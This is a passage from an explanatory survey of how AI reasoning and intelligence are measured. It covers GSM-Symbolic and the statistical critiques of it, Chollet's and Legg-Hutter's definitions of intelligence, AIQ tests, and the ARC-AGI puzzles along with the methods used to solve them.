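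Even small models can now solve the simplest letter-string problems in the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested Qwen 3-4B, which has about four billion parameters, and a Gemma model from Google. After two worked examples, both largely solved problems that replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Problems that replace the first letter with the one before it in the alphabet were harder. Gemma got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time, although it always copied the unchanged third letter correctly. Text usually lists the alphabet forwards, so a habit learned from it would produce this difference. People also find the alphabet harder to recite backwards.

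The same study looked at which parts of the networks produced the answers. The networks processed letter strings and simpler patterns such as ABA in the same three stages, but only some of the components were the same for both. This suggests that the procedure is partly general and partly specific to the task, which would be hard to tell from scores alone.

### GSM-Symbolic

GSM1k tested whether models did worse on new school arithmetic problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) instead turned 100 problems from an older test, GSM8K, into templates and filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. Another set, GSM-NoOp, added remarks that should not change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's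 o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

These are the percentages correct for six of the 25 models:

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
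| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that current models cannot reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data. The middle column is weak support for this, since the scores of GPT-4o and o1-mini did not fall. Some of the other results look like transcription errors. For example, two versions of Gemma 7B scored 50% and 33% on the original problems but have identical scores on all but one of the sets with new names and numbers.

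Chance could explain some of the smaller drops. If a model can solve 80% of such problems, its score on a sample of 100 has a standard error of 4 percentage points. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, by Desi Ivanova and colleagues (ICLR Blogposts), uses the study by Mirzadeh and colleagues as an example of weak statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their own test but concede that the drops are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions.

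Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models with a method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Only eight models' scores differed significantly between the original problems and those with new names and numbers. The new problems also had larger numbers on average, and when the researchers adjusted for this, four of the eight differences were no longer significant. Since all the models took the same 100 original problems, this flaw could have lowered many scores at once. But a non-significant drop may still be real, and the rerun left out OpenAI's models and any newer ones.

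Changing the instructions revealed different causes for the drop in different models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model could write a program to do the arithmetic, so its problem was probably calculation. Gemma 2B's drop disappeared when the model had to list the known quantities first, which suggests it had been losing track of them. Długosz and colleagues found only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, for which learned patterns seemed the best explanation.

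The losses from irrelevant remarks are far too large to be chance, but many of the remarks may not have been irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a new test of GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple, where Mirzadeh and colleagues did their research, never released the GSM-NoOp problems, so Claude Opus wrote 945 new ones. On the full set, scores fell by almost the same amount as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the remarks to be truly irrelevant. On the problems with those remarks, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses were statistically distinguishable from zero.

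Both studies tested GPT-4o, so its recovery cannot be due to progress in AI. One rejected remark said that bags had held 8 kilograms each the previous season, which a solver might reasonably take into account. But the selection may also have favoured the models, because a language model may well call a remark ambiguous if the remark tends to mislead other language models. When Claude judged the remarks, it kept 36% instead of 12%, and the losses were still indistinguishable from zero. Neither study gave the problems to people, whose answers could have shown which remarks mislead a careful reader.

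Ambiguity also does not explain all of the original study's results. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed Llama 3 8B eight solved examples in which such a remark had no bearing on the right answer, and its score did not improve. If uncertainty about what the questioner meant had been the only problem, the examples should have raised the score.

### What a drop can show

The difficulty in all these disputes is that an altered item can remove one source of success and add a new source of failure. Suppose a system can do the intended reasoning on a share *r* of the items. On the rest, it gets the familiar version right with probability *h*, through memory or habit, and habit never helps on the altered version. The altered version also needs a further sub-skill, which works with probability *s*. If these are independent,

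familiar score = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *h*

altered score = *r* × *s*

Two systems can both fall from 80% to 50% for different reasons. One has *r* = 0.5, *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, so it reasons on half the items and gets the rest of its correct answers from habit. The other has *r* = 0.8, *h* = 0 and *s* = 0.625, so it never relies on habit but often lacks the sub-skill. Because their scores are the same, only further tests can tell them apart.

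The most common control is to give both versions to people. This is necessary because people also do worse on some unfamiliar versions. In the 2024 study by Webb and colleagues, people found a step of two letters harder than a step of one. Wu, Qiu and colleagues suggest that people can adapt to new conditions given enough time, but did not test this. Even when people do equally well on both versions, this shows only that the change is easy for people. It does not establish *s* for a model, which may count poorly but easily recall a thousand digits.

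Researchers therefore also need to test the sub-skill on its own, as Lewis and Mitchell did by asking for the next letter. They should keep other sources of difficulty, such as the size of the numbers, the same in both versions of the problem, and give the model the same instructions, tools and room for working. To test whether code helps, for example, they should allow written reasoning both with and without code.

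The comparison should also be made item by item. *TEMPER* (2026), a study of emotionally worded arithmetic problems, uses McNemar's test, which counts the items a model solves in only one version:

χ² = (*a* − *b*)² ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the number solved only in the original version and *b* the number solved only in the altered one. If a model loses 15 of 100 problems and gains 5, its score falls by 10 points and χ² is 5, above the usual significance threshold of 3.84. If it loses 45 and gains 35, the score also falls by 10 points, but χ² is only 1.25, so the drop could easily be chance.

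Researchers should also look at how the model reached its answers. When GPT-4 used code to solve letter-string problems, 46% of its errors followed a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in an earlier study by Lewis and Mitchell. Marking those answers wrong understates the ability of both GPT-4 and people. Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to check whether each written step is valid and whether the steps produced the answer, because a correct answer can come from a shortcut. Researchers can also ask a model to state its rule, as they have with the ConceptARC grid puzzles.

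Success on an altered problem also needs checking, because developers can train models on problems generated from public templates such as GSM-Symbolic's. A model trained on thousands of problems with shuffled alphabets may solve the next one only because it has seen so many like it.

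## Intelligence defined as efficient learning

Researchers can keep altering test items, but developers can keep training models on the altered ones. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed measuring learning itself. On this view, a system is intelligent to the extent that it gains a lot of skill at unfamiliar tasks from little built-in knowledge and little practice. The argument has four steps:

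1. Developers can make a system good at a known task by building in knowledge about it.
2. They can also do it by giving the system enough training data.
3. Neither method has to make the system any better at other tasks.
4. Skill at a known task is therefore poor evidence of intelligence unless one also knows how much knowledge and data went into it.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is an example of a system with built-in knowledge. It beat the world champion in 1997, but neither the machine nor what its builders learned from making it was much use beyond similar board games.

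To illustrate the effect of training data, Chollet imagines a program that stores video game situations, each with a good response. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its response. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well just by looking up responses. OpenAI Five, a real system, had practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years when it beat top human players at a restricted version. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and within days players who were not champions had found reliable ways to win.

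Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in AI systems. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, using abilities that also help with learning other things.

The argument shows that a system can gain skill from data without gaining breadth, but not that this always happens. Language models, for example, have gained both by training on text about nearly everything. In 2019 Chollet accepted that methods derived from the neural networks of the time might generalise more strongly, but he held that high skill alone could not demonstrate this.

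### Chollet's formula

In simplified form, the formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

The scope is the set of tasks the evaluator wants the system to be able to learn, and the value of each task is how much the evaluator cares about it. Skill is how well the system does a task after training. Priors are the information the system has about the task before training, and experience is the information it gets from training. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond the training.

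To put the last three on one scale, Chollet uses algorithmic complexity. The complexity of a string of symbols, *H*(*s*), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A trillion zeros have a low complexity, because a short loop can print them, but a trillion random digits usually need an enormous program. *H*(*s* | *t*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *s* when it can also read *t*. Let *S* be the shortest program that does the task well enough, and *T* the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. Then

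priors = [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | system at the start)] ÷ *H*(*S*)

experience = sum over training steps of [*H*(*S* | system now) − *H*(*S* | system now, new data)] ÷ *H*(*S*)

generalisation difficulty = *H*(*S* | *T*, system at the start) ÷ *H*(*S*)

Priors are the share of the solution the system already contains. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts, so adding an encyclopedia of botany to a chess program would barely lower its score.

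Experience includes only information that is relevant to the task and new to the system. If a fast learner gets all it needs from the first 10 of 100 lessons, the other 90 do not count against it, but all 100 count against a slow learner that needs them.

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that neither the training examples nor the system's initial knowledge supplies. (Chollet's verbal definition gives the opposite share, but his formula and the explanation after it make the meaning clear.) Suppose a system has to label points on a line as true or false, and its training examples are −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". If the test includes −0.1 (true), that rule fails, while a longer program that copies the label of the nearest example succeeds. If the shortest rule were good enough for the test, the generalisation difficulty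 would be zero, and the task would add nothing to the system's score.

Suppose three systems learn a card game well enough to win 80% of their games. The shortest program that plays this well is 1,000 bits long. Systems A and B both start with knowledge worth 200 of those bits. A gets another 400 from a few practice games and works out the remaining 400 for itself. B keeps forgetting what it has seen, so the same facts are new to it many times, and its experience adds up to 1,800 bits. C's developers built in 900 bits of strategy, so it needs only 50 from practice and has 50 left to work out.

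| System | Skill | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

A's score is more than three times B's, although they get the same results at cards. C practised least but has the lowest score, because its developers left it so little to work out.

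### From the formula to a test

Nobody can compute these scores exactly for real systems. To prove that a program is the shortest for a task, a researcher would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time and others run forever, and there is no general method for telling them apart. A researcher who finds a short program therefore knows only that the task's complexity is no greater than that program's length.

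A practical test has to keep most of the quantities fixed and measure the remaining one. Chollet recommends giving all the systems the same tasks, requiring the same level of skill and comparing only systems with similar priors. The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience to reach that level. The tasks must also be new to the developers. For example, a tester could take an AI system trained on Dota 2 and measure how much practice it needs to become good at League of Legends, another game of the same type.

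Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, by contrast, gave every model the same practice and compared the resulting skill. Chollet's own puzzle test, now called ARC-AGI, also gives every test taker the same practice, a few examples of each puzzle. All such tests count games or examples instead of measuring how much relevant information they contain, though one example may be far more informative than another.

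### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter had proposed a different measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected some 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game or a maze. An agent *π* has the score

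Υ(*π*) = sum over all environments *μ* of 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *V* is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1, and *K* is the environment's algorithmic complexity in bits. The sum includes every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within that limit. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 30-bit environment has a weight of about one billionth.

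The weights are meant to reward agents that prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests count 10 as correct because it follows from the simpler rule. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on performance in many environments but rejects their use of Occam's razor.

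An agent gets a high score by doing well in many simple environments, and learning fast helps because the agent can then collect more reward. Legg and Hutter show that Deep Blue would score lower than a very simple program that records which actions have brought reward in which situations and usually repeats the best one, because Deep Blue can only play chess, while the simple program can learn basic patterns almost anywhere. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run because it considers every possible environment and every future course of events.

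The two measures disagree about Block's machine, which looks up every reply it gives in a conversation. Legg and Hutter would call such a machine intelligent if it worked in enough environments: "We simply do not care whether the agent is efficient". It would score close to zero on Chollet's formula, because its programmers had built in the whole solution.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the Legg-Hutter score depends almost entirely on environments of 100 bits or less, though almost all environments are more complex than that. If the rules of chess took 1,000 bits to write down, chess would have a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹ in the score, and everyday life would presumably have far less.

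Complexity also depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-symbol command for chess, chess would be one of the simplest environments, and Deep Blue could score higher than the simple learner. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of language can change the ranking, but expect it to matter little for highly capable agents as long as the language is simple.

### Tests based on universal intelligence

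The Legg-Hutter score is no easier to compute than Chollet's, but it is easier to estimate by sampling. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call their estimate the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. The test works as follows:

1. A computer writes random programs in a language with only a handful of commands. Short programs come up more often, so simple environments automatically get more weight.
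2. Each program serves as a small game. The agent chooses a symbol, and the program returns an observation and a reward between −100 and 100.
3. The agent plays each game twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random averages zero.
4. The AIQ is the agent's average reward over all the games.

Most agents played 10,000 sampled games. When each game lasted 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the expected order. Random choice scored lowest, followed by an agent that ignored its observations, then several versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation. MC-AIXI, a workable approximation of AIXI, scored highest. Small changes to the language made no real difference, but Legg and Veness tried only one basic language. *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, a 2018 replication, got similar results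 for the simpler agents but different ones for MC-AIXI.

Researchers have since extended the test to newer learning methods that use neural networks, as in Vadinský and Dvorák's *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (2025).

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) had also sampled environments for their "universal anytime" test, designed for any kind of test taker. In a related experiment, people did no better than Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments had random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. If so, the test mostly measured something other than what people usually mean by intelligence.

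Hernández-Orallo's sequence test from the 1990s, the C-test, comes from the same tradition. In items given by Legg and Hutter, the sequence a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which alternates between two simpler sequences, continues with g and has a complexity of 12. Such ratings take a lot of computation. According to Legg and Veness, rating a program of 15 symbols meant running more than 2 trillion programs. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a C-test that uses language models as its reference.

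Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, criticise random sampling because it seldom produces complex environments and because nobody can tell what a random program tests. Their own measure, also called AIQ, uses existing tests. It represents each test as a point whose distance from the origin is the test's complexity, which they estimate from the size of the smallest neural networks that can reach each level of performance. Tests that require different skills lie in different directions. They then move each point towards the origin according to the system's results. The system's AIQ is the volume that the points enclose, so adding an easier test of the same skill does not increase it.

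So far they have used six tests of image recognition and pole balancing, most of which they acknowledge are trivial for modern systems. Their measure rewards breadth but not efficiency, since two systems with the same results get the same score however much each practised.

### Does pretraining count as experience?

Chollet's formula counts what a language model learned in pretraining, its initial training on text, as priors if the evaluator tests the finished model on a new task, or as experience if the evaluator judges the whole process from an untrained network onwards. Priors and experience are both in the denominator, so developers cannot avoid the penalty for pretraining by relabelling it.

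Evolution should then count for people, whose brains were shaped by hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. Chollet replies that evolution can pass on only a little information, about things that affected survival and stayed the same for a very long time. People therefore cannot be born with a vast amount of specifically human knowledge, and they share most of their innate knowledge with other primates.

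People also learn from much less text. Someone who reads or hears 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 20 years. Some recent Qwen models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much. But most of that text is irrelevant to any given puzzle, so the ratio does not measure how much more relevant information the model has had.

This reply works better for knowledge than for the ability to learn. Evolution also gave people strategies for learning, such as looking for causes. Chollet does not want a test to correct for these, because they are part of the intelligence the test is meant to measure. But pretraining may teach a model strategies for learning from the examples in a prompt. If people's innate strategies count as intelligence, it is hard to see why a model's learned strategies should count against it. Chollet concedes that the line between knowledge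 and learning strategies is partly subjective.

What to count therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone comparing two ways of building AI systems should count all the training data, because the purpose of those methods is to turn data into skill. An employer who wants to give a finished model a new job mainly needs to know how fast it will learn that job.

### Why use human core knowledge as the standard?

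Every learner needs some assumptions, because countless rules fit any handful of examples. A test therefore has to take some knowledge for granted. Chollet chooses what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, the assumptions people seem to be born with:

- Objects hold together, continue to exist when out of sight and affect each other only by contact.
- Some objects are agents, which pursue goals.
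- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

People cannot set these assumptions aside for a test, but developers can build them into a machine. A test should not require acquired knowledge, such as language or the meaning of an arrow.

Chollet also argues that there is no all-purpose intelligence to measure instead. A physically fit person can run, swim and climb, but could not survive on Venus, and human thinking is similarly specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point.

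Legg and Hutter want a measure that does not favour any species, but their score depends on the choice of programming language, so it also rests on an arbitrary standard. The human standard is at least clearly connected to tasks people care about.

One weakness of Chollet's test is that psychologists have not settled which knowledge is innate, as he acknowledges. Another is that the test suits language models badly. One of his guidelines is that "AI systems with more extensive priors should not be benchmarked using such a test", and language models have trained on vast amounts of text about objects, numbers and shapes. A high score could therefore reflect that knowledge rather than efficient learning. A low score is easier to interpret, provided the model can read the puzzles. If a model has more relevant knowledge than a person but still learns less from the same examples, it is the less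 efficient learner.

### Why care about efficiency if the system performs?

Chollet agrees that performance is the right measure when only the task matters. For example, a mathematician who wants a theorem proved has no reason to mind that the model trained on trillions of words.

Legg and Hutter go further and leave the efficient use of resources out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent because its brain was smaller. This is convincing about brain size, but Chollet's formula counts information, not brain size, energy or computing time. Legg and Hutter also give credit for learning quickly from data.

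Efficiency matters to a user when there is little data to learn from or the job keeps changing. For example, a new employee may have to learn a company's own software from a short manual and a few examples, and practice on other companies' software won't have covered everything. On a task like this, a system that learns efficiently should do better than one that has the same test scores but needs thousands of examples.

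When Chollet proposed the ARC-AGI puzzles, nobody had yet established what a score on them predicted, even for people. Dhar and colleagues later found that models' scores were only weakly related to users' preferences and to results on practical tasks such as answering questions. But developers have plenty of training data for such tasks, so efficient learning may make little difference to how well models do them. A better check would be to give models unfamiliar jobs and see whether those with higher scores learn them faster.

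### Can one number rank all learners?

A learner that starts slowly can end up ahead of one that starts fast. In an example from Legg and Hutter, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points a round. Another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 point a round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 points to 36. After 640 rounds they are level, and after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. Game length also mattered in the AIQ test, where MC-AIXI came first in long games but not in short ones.

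Even when the level of skill is fixed, as Chollet recommends, the comparison still depends on which level is chosen. The first agent reaches 0.9 points a round with less experience, but only the second ever reaches 1 point.

The ranking also depends on the relative value of the tasks. Suppose learner X scores 2 on language tasks and 0.5 on spatial ones, while learner Y scores 1 on both. If the two kinds of task have equal value, X averages 1.25 and Y averages 1. If spatial tasks make up 80% of the value, X averages only 0.8 and Y ranks higher.

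Chollet accepts this. He treats intelligence as relative to a scope and does not claim that his definition is the only valid one. Others think efficiency is only part of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts efficiency as one sign of intelligence but questions whether it is all that people ordinarily mean by the word. Chen considers six definitions, including learning efficiency, and prefers one based on predicting the future and benefiting from the predictions.

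A single score can still rank learners once an evaluator has chosen the tasks, their values and the level of skill. Someone with different needs would find it more useful to see how each learner's skill grows with practice on each kind of task.

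## Tests of learning from a few examples

Chollet published a test along with his definition in 2019, but others had already built tests of learning from a few examples. In 1967 the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published 100 puzzles, each with six pictures on the left and six on the right. The solver must say what the left-hand pictures share and the right-hand ones lack, for instance that they all show triangles. Omniglot, by Brenden Lake and colleagues, is a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. In its best-known task, the test taker sees one drawing of an unfamiliar character and picks another drawing of it out of 20. In 2015 a program by Lake and colleagues made slightly fewer errors than people, but they had built knowledge of pen strokes into it. The task is also the same every time, so a system can practise it on other alphabets, whereas Chollet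 wanted a different rule in every puzzle.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

A puzzle in Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, starts with a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. One hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test taker then gets another grid and has to build the grid that the rule produces from it, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025*. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The test taker has two attempts, and an attempt counts only if every cell is right.

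Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, discuss an easy puzzle with three-by-three grids, in which each row of the input has one grey cell and two black ones. Here are two pairs and a test input that follow its rule:

| | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, input | grey on the right | grey in the middle | grey on the left |
| Pair 1, output | all green | all yellow | all red |
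| Pair 2, input | grey on the left | grey in the middle | grey on the left |
| Pair 2, output | all red | all yellow | all red |
| Test input | grey on the right | grey on the left | grey in the middle |

Both pairs fit the rule that a row turns red if its grey cell is on the left, yellow if it is in the middle and green if it is on the right. The first pair alone would also fit a rule that the top row turns green, the middle row yellow and the bottom row red, but the second pair rules that out because its top row is red. Going by the grey cells, the answer is a green row, a red row and a yellow row.

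Unlike in RAVEN, the solver builds the answer instead of choosing it, so there are no answer options to exploit. The puzzles use no words and require only core knowledge of objects, numbers and space.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format but harder puzzles. Many of them combine several rules, or use symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out from the pairs. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public puzzles for training, 120 public ones for evaluation, 120 semi-private ones and 120 private ones.

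The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, runs a yearly contest on the private set. Entries must run offline on four modest graphics processors and finish within 12 hours. Companies' largest models cannot run under these conditions, so the foundation tests them on the semi-private set.

### How well people do

Two people tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every puzzle. This shows that people can solve the puzzles, but two people are too few to establish norms.

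For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested over 400 people who had no special training, according to its report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved it in two attempts or fewer. On average, about nine or ten people tried each puzzle, according to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. The foundation therefore says people can solve 100% of the puzzles.

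This does not mean that a typical person would score 100%. Suppose only 30% of people can solve a certain puzzle and ten people try it. The chance that at least two of them succeed is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ − 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.85

so the foundation would probably keep a puzzle that most people fail. It did report that 75% of the people who attempted a test input solved it, on average. But the forum post argues that this average mostly reflects the large public training set. If the hidden puzzles are harder than those, the average on them is below 75%.

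The foundation says people typically take about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, though it earlier gave 2.7 minutes for ARC-AGI-2. These people were volunteers from the general public, not a sample matched to the population, so an ARC-AGI score can't properly be converted to an IQ.

### Searching for a program

In the first contest, in 2020, the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program search. The method is simple:

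1. Programmers write a library of operations, such as "rotate the grid" or "crop to the largest object".
2. For each puzzle, the computer tries combinations of these operations on the example inputs.
3. It keeps any combination that produces all the example outputs and applies it to the test input.

With 100 operations there are 10,000 two-step programs but 100 million four-step ones, so the search soon becomes too slow. It also cannot find a rule that needs an operation nobody wrote, so, as with ANALOGY, the people who chose the operations did part of the work of solving the problems.

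Program search has improved since then. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) presents AlexNot, a 2026 program without any neural network. AlexNot looks for the program that describes the example pairs most briefly, using pattern-matchers for core knowledge to guide the search. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, with about 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle.

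A language model can replace the hand-written library, because it can write programs in a general language such as Python. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt got about 50% on ARC-AGI-1 by having GPT-4o write many programs for each puzzle and keeping those that reproduced the example pairs. Later systems also show the model where its programs went wrong and prompt it for better ones. In Jeremy Berman's version, the model writes and revises instructions in plain English instead of programs. With xAI's Grok-4, this version reached 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026).

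### Training on the puzzle itself

Neural networks did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 until contestants stopped keeping their numbers fixed during the test. The winning team of 2024, the ARChitects, trained a language model further on every single puzzle. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, describe how such test-time training works:

1. Before the contest, the team trains a language model to write out answer grids as text, using many public and generated puzzles.
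2. When a test puzzle arrives, software turns its example pairs into practice puzzles. It can hold back one pair as the question and use the others as the examples. It also rotates, reflects and recolours the grids.
3. The model trains briefly on this practice material.
4. The model produces several candidate answers. The software ranks them by how probable the model finds each one when it sees the puzzle in different orientations and colours.

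In step 2, a puzzle with four pairs gives four practice puzzles. Each has eight orientations, which makes 32 puzzles before any recolouring. The ARChitects scored 53.5% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Another team reached 55.5% but did not publish its solution. The best score before the 2024 contest was 33%, according to ARC Prize (2024).

Test-time training fits Chollet's idea of intelligence rather well, because the system acquires a skill from a handful of examples. The private score reflects both step 3 and the practice in step 1, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

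### OpenAI's o3

In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, at a cost of about $20 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize's announcement. The Decoder, a technology news site, calls this score a major turning point. With 172 times as much computing, o3 reached 87.5%. ARC Prize later raised its cost estimate for the cheaper run to about $200 a puzzle, which would put the other run above $30,000 a puzzle.

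OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on about 300 puzzles, three quarters of the public training set. The rules allow this because the public puzzles are meant to teach the format and the core knowledge, but most people had not practised on any puzzles.

Those 300 puzzles cannot explain the whole result. Ordinary language models also had access to the public puzzles, which had been online since 2019, and still scored badly. The foundation reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that even in March 2026 the latest models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answered without reasoning first. It concludes that written reasoning during the test gave language models their first real ability to adapt to new problems. The comparison is imperfect because reasoning models also get extra training on problems with checkable answers, some of which may have been ARC puzzles.

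Long reasoning is not always necessary. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while the more thorough Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. The length of a system's reasoning is therefore a poor guide to the puzzle's difficulty.

### Very small networks

Some entries are very small. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has seven million adjustable numbers, less than a thousandth as many as a typical small language model. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers. In each round it updates the notes several times, using the question and the draft, and then updates the draft. It gives its answer after up to 16 rounds. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. A revised version scored 50.0% and 8.3%, according to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026).

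*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the unusual way these networks learn from the example pairs. Before the test, the developers split every puzzle into its separate pairs and train the network on all of them, including the example pairs from the test puzzles. The network learns a code for each puzzle, and at the test it receives only that code and the test input. This is fair, because the example pairs are provided for learning and the network has never trained on a test answer. But unlike a person or a language model, the network cannot attempt a new puzzle until someone trains it on that puzzle's example pairs.

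Such training can be cheap. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports that a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card scored about the same as TRM on the public puzzles.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Andrew Gu, has only 76,000 adjustable numbers. For each puzzle, it starts from random values and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. It searches for the shortest description of the puzzle, on the principle that the rule behind the pairs is probably simple. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, as many as the 2020 winner, and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

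CompressARC had no practice, so practice can't explain its score. Its designers did build in some relevant knowledge, for example that a rule usually still works after the colours are swapped. In Chollet's formula, this knowledge counts as priors, and the system's experience is close to zero. Its low score on ARC-AGI-2 suggests that this much knowledge with so little practice is not enough to solve many of the harder puzzles.

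### Generated puzzles

NVARC, the team of two NVIDIA researchers that won the 2025 contest, took the opposite approach. It generated a huge number of artificial puzzles and trained a language model with four billion parameters on 3.26 million samples, many of them altered copies of the same puzzles. With test-time training added, the model scored 24.03% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, costing 20 cents a puzzle. The second-place team, which relied less on generated puzzles, scored 16.53%.

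More puzzles do not automatically help. Nguyen and Trinh wrote software that invented 12,000 rules and made 95,993 puzzles from them. It rejected any puzzle whose pairs also fitted one of a shortlist of similar rules, or that one of 12 simple tricks could solve. They then trained NVARC's released model further, in different ways, and tested it on the semi-private set:

| Further training | Score (%) |
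|---|---|
| None | 28.96 |
| 1,920 real puzzles | 31.72 |
| The real puzzles and all 95,993 generated ones | 28.61 |

The same model's scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points between runs, so the first and last results are effectively the same. The generated puzzles did not improve the score and may have cancelled the benefit of the real ones.

One likely reason is that the generated puzzles did not look much like real ARC puzzles. The output grid had the same size and shape as the input in about 10% of the generated pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. The model had also already trained on millions of samples. If generated puzzles help mainly when they resemble the test, training on them builds familiarity with ARC more than a general skill at finding rules. The experiment fits that explanation but was not designed to test it.

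### ARC-AGI-2 in 2026

Companies' models overtook the contest entries at the end of 2025. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45% on the semi-private set at $77 a puzzle, and the start-up Poetiq then scored 54% at $31. Poetiq wrote software that made an existing model, Gemini 3 Pro, propose solutions, check them and try again. On its own, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at 81 cents a puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq had reached 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by Christmas, though on the public puzzles.

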